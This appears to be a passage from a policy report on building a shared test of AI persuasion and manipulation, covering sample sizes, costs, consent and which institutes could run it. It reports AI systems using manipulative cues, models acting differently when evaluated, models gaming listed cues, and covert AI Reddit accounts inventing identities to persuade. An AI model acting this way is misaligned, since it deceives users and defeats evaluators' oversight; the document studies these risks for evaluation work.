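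Much of what a shared measurement would need already exists. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes with published testing protocols, and its study ran on Deliberate Lab, a platform for live experiments with people and AI systems. Google DeepMind also has a research agreement with the AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the largest persuasion experiments, so the two organisations could plausibly combine their methods.

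### What each community would have to add

Ethicists need a judgement of how a chatbot persuades people. Evaluators could count manipulative cues in the same conversations they use to measure attitude shift. They could also compare two versions of a chatbot that make the same arguments, one with appeals to guilt and one without. Experts disagree about borderline cues, so evaluators should report the level of disagreement along with the count.

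It would also help to measure whether people notice the manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulative design in conversations, let participants flag suspicious messages as they read them and separately recorded whether they followed the recommendations that came with those messages. A test that recorded only the final decision couldn't distinguish someone who recognises a guilt trip and stays anyway from someone who never notices it. But no count can settle whether a particular tactic is acceptable. If 9% of a chatbot's replies contain a manipulative cue, people still have to decide whether that is too many for a shop or a children's tutor.

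Security specialists need to measure reach and coordination, which they can't do by studying conversations between one person and one chatbot. The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that they tested neither the manipulation of groups nor the use of models to write material for influence campaigns. An experiment could show some participants one agent making five arguments, and others five apparent strangers making one argument each. If the second group changed their views more, the difference would come from the appearance of agreement, which is the main danger that Schroeder and colleagues see in AI swarms. Researchers would have to measure reach outside the laboratory, for example by using platforms' records of how many real users see and answer a swarm's accounts.

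Alignment researchers want to know what a model does when nobody has asked it to persuade. Google DeepMind's goal-only condition comes close to testing this, but the chatbot was still instructed to persuade people. A better test for this purpose would be to give a model ordinary work, such as summarising a contract, and count any attempts to influence the reader's decision. Such attempts may be rare. If a model made one in 1% of conversations, evaluators would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

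They also need to know how models affect expert reviewers, who may be harder to persuade than volunteers from a survey website but can do more damage when they are wrong. Researchers could give reviewers work of known quality, with and without the model's explanation, and measure the share of faulty work they approved. If the explanation raised that share from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming the reviews were independent. Few organisations have that many specialists to spare, and several reviews by one specialist aren't fully independent.

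### How many people a test needs

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ difference²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the formula simplifies to 9,800 divided by the square of the difference.

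| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 196 |
| 5 points | 392 | 784 |
| 3 points | 1,089 | 2,178 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 19,600 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. A study therefore needs few people to show that a chatbot persuades at all, since 58 per group would be enough to detect the 13-point shifts in the 2026 experiments. It needs many more to show that a new model is slightly more persuasive than the last one. The newer GPT-4o beat the older version by 3.5 points, and a company would have needed 800 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

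Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour. At that rate a 25-minute session would cost £5, before the recruitment website's fees and the researchers' salaries. The table shows the cost of comparing one model with one control group.

| Test | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One subject in one country | 784 people, £3,920 | 4,900 people, £24,500 |
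| Three subjects in three countries | 7,056 people, £35,280 | 44,100 people, £220,500 |

A large AI company could afford any of these, but finding enough participants may be harder than paying them. If an institute ran the largest version on 20 models a year, it would need 882,000 sessions, or 294,000 in each country. The survey website that Chen and colleagues used has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so each would have to take part more than twice a year for this test alone. People who repeatedly talk to persuasive chatbots may also start to respond differently from the public.

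The follow-up would require a larger sample because the remaining effect would be smaller. If a chatbot produced a shift of 5 points and 38% of it remained after five weeks, as in the tuition-fee experiment, researchers would need to detect a shift of 1.9 points. That would take about 2,700 returning participants per group, so researchers would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by having models tested at the same time share a control group. To detect a 5-point effect, ten models would need 7,840 people with separate control groups but only 4,312 with a shared one. Researchers can also adjust for people's initial opinions, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did. If initial and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8, this would remove 64% of the variation in final ratings, and the 2,450 people per group would fall to about 880.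 The reduction would be smaller for subjects on which people's opinions are less stable.

Running many comparisons also makes false alarms more likely. If a model had no effect in any of nine combinations of subject and country, there would still be about a 37% chance that at least one result looked significant. A stricter standard for each comparison would reduce that risk, but the study would need more participants.

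Time may matter as much as money. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* began its first study shortly before developers released more capable models. The experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Tests of cyberattack skills are easier to repeat because they don't need human participants. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the AI Security Institute took five months to build one such test, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed in just over five hours.

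Testing every new model on tens of thousands of people therefore isn't realistic. A company could begin with automated tests of whether the model attempts to manipulate, then run an experiment with about 800 people, and pay for the full version only if one of these raised concerns or the model was much more capable than its predecessor. The automated tests would depend on how realistically they simulate people. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark that gives each simulated participant a detailed private history, includes 1,000 such cases. But in part of the work, one language model played both speakers and evaluated the result, so a mistaken assumption about how people respond could affect both the conversation and its score.

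### Results that depend on the setting

A test on a single topic could mislead badly. Across the ten British policies that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used, the AI systems' lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A company that could choose its own topic could therefore report a lead more than three times as large as on another topic. Drawing topics at random from a shared set would prevent this.

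The ranking of models by persuasiveness may be more stable than the size of their effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 the least, and the ranking was mostly consistent across two issues. Two issues are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the Google DeepMind study found that results in finance, health and public policy did not predict one another well. Indian participants also responded differently from British and American ones. A common test should therefore report a separate result for each subject and country, because an average could hide a serious problem in one of them.

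Models may also behave differently when tested. The European Commission treats a system that suspends unwanted behaviour during an evaluation as a possible case of prohibited deception. Even without such deception, the Google DeepMind model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with people. Evaluators would therefore have to compare test results with samples of ordinary conversations, which raises privacy questions.

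Safeguards also affect the results. The AI Security Institute ran its cyberattack test without the safeguards that usually stop a model from assisting in attacks, which is a sensible way to find out what the model can do. A persuasion test without safeguards would be useful to security specialists who worry about stolen or modified models, but it would overstate the persuasion that ordinary customers encounter. A full assessment would need tests with and without safeguards.

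A persuasion test can also help someone build a more persuasive system. The British researchers needed records of earlier conversations to make their small open model more persuasive. A shared archive of conversations, each labelled with its effect, would give everyone the same kind of material. For this reason, and because the conversations often contain personal information, the AI Security Institute doesn't let its researchers share transcripts with outsiders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released 24 example conversations, along with the numerical data needed to reproduce their results.

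This restriction conflicts with what ethicists need, because nobody can judge a method of influence from only an attitude shift and a count of claims. Approved researchers could read the transcripts on secure computers without taking copies, as some do with medical records. They could then check each other's judgements, but people outside the approved group would have to trust them.

Companies might also train their models to pass. A model trained to avoid eight listed cues could learn to use one that isn't listed, and a model trained to be unpersuasive on known questions might become less informative. Changing some of the questions and cues each year would help, but would make it harder to compare models from different years.

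### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Volunteers know they are in a study, which may change how they respond. University of Zurich researchers avoided this problem by running covert AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, whose users did not know they were taking part in an experiment. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-written comments, and the researchers told its moderators only after the experiment, which became public in 2025.

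The accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. Besides the supposed rape victim and trauma counsellor, Linch mentions an account that posed as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People could not weigh these claims properly because each depended on experience the speaker did not have. The experiment therefore caused process harm even to users whose opinions did not change, and some may have responded to the supposed victim by sharing painful experiences of their own.

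ChangeMyView's users had agreed to argue with other people under the forum's rules. They ask strangers to challenge them, but that isn't the same as agreeing to be research subjects. The fact that covert manipulators won't ask for consent either is a reason to study them, but it doesn't entitle researchers to treat the public the same way.

The experiment also produced less usable evidence than its realism suggests. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the backlash, so outsiders can't properly check the claim that the accounts outperformed 98% of the forum's users. A university committee had reviewed the plan beforehand, which suggests a shared test would need stricter rules than a local review provides.

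Consent doesn't require researchers to reveal everything in advance. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. Google DeepMind misled its participants about the charities and investments, then explained the truth in a video and a text and made them pass a quiz on it. These people had at least chosen to join a study, and they learned afterwards what had happened.

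A forum could use a similar arrangement. Members could agree that some accounts in a separate section might be AI systems over the next three months, and the researchers could reveal which ones at the end. People who agreed might be more suspicious than usual, so the result would probably understate the effect of covert accounts. Expert reviewers could also agree in advance that some of the work they checked would contain deliberate errors. Their employers would have to let them refuse without penalty.

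### Who could run a common test

The AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to run a shared measurement because it has run large persuasion experiments and often tests models before their release. It also publishes Inspect, free software for evaluating models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. The automated part of a persuasion test could spread the same way. However, the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

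This weakness became apparent in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it had already missed one important model that month because Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

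On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By December the institute had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident about the latest models but that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

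A common test would be safer if it didn't depend on one institute. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. These could serve as backups and, because persuasion varies between countries, could also recruit local participants and write questions that make sense to them. The AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to demand access to a model. The Office could therefore require a persuasion test from a company that had assessed the risk poorly, even if the Office paid another organisation to run the experiment.

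Standards bodies could settle the definitions, minimum sample sizes and reporting format, so that a 5-point shift meant the same thing in Tokyo and Paris. They would be less suited to choosing the questions, because these need to change more often than standards usually do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service could certify private firms that evaluate AI systems for the government. If certification covered persuasion tests, a developer could hire a certified firm without asking a foreign government for approval. But the developer would be paying its own examiner, so someone else would need to choose the questions and check a sample of the results.

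Universities and other independent evaluators can test public models without anyone's permission. They could also repeat a company's own experiment, which matters because Google DeepMind has so far tested only its own model for manipulation. But they would discover any large jump in persuasiveness only after customers had started using the model.
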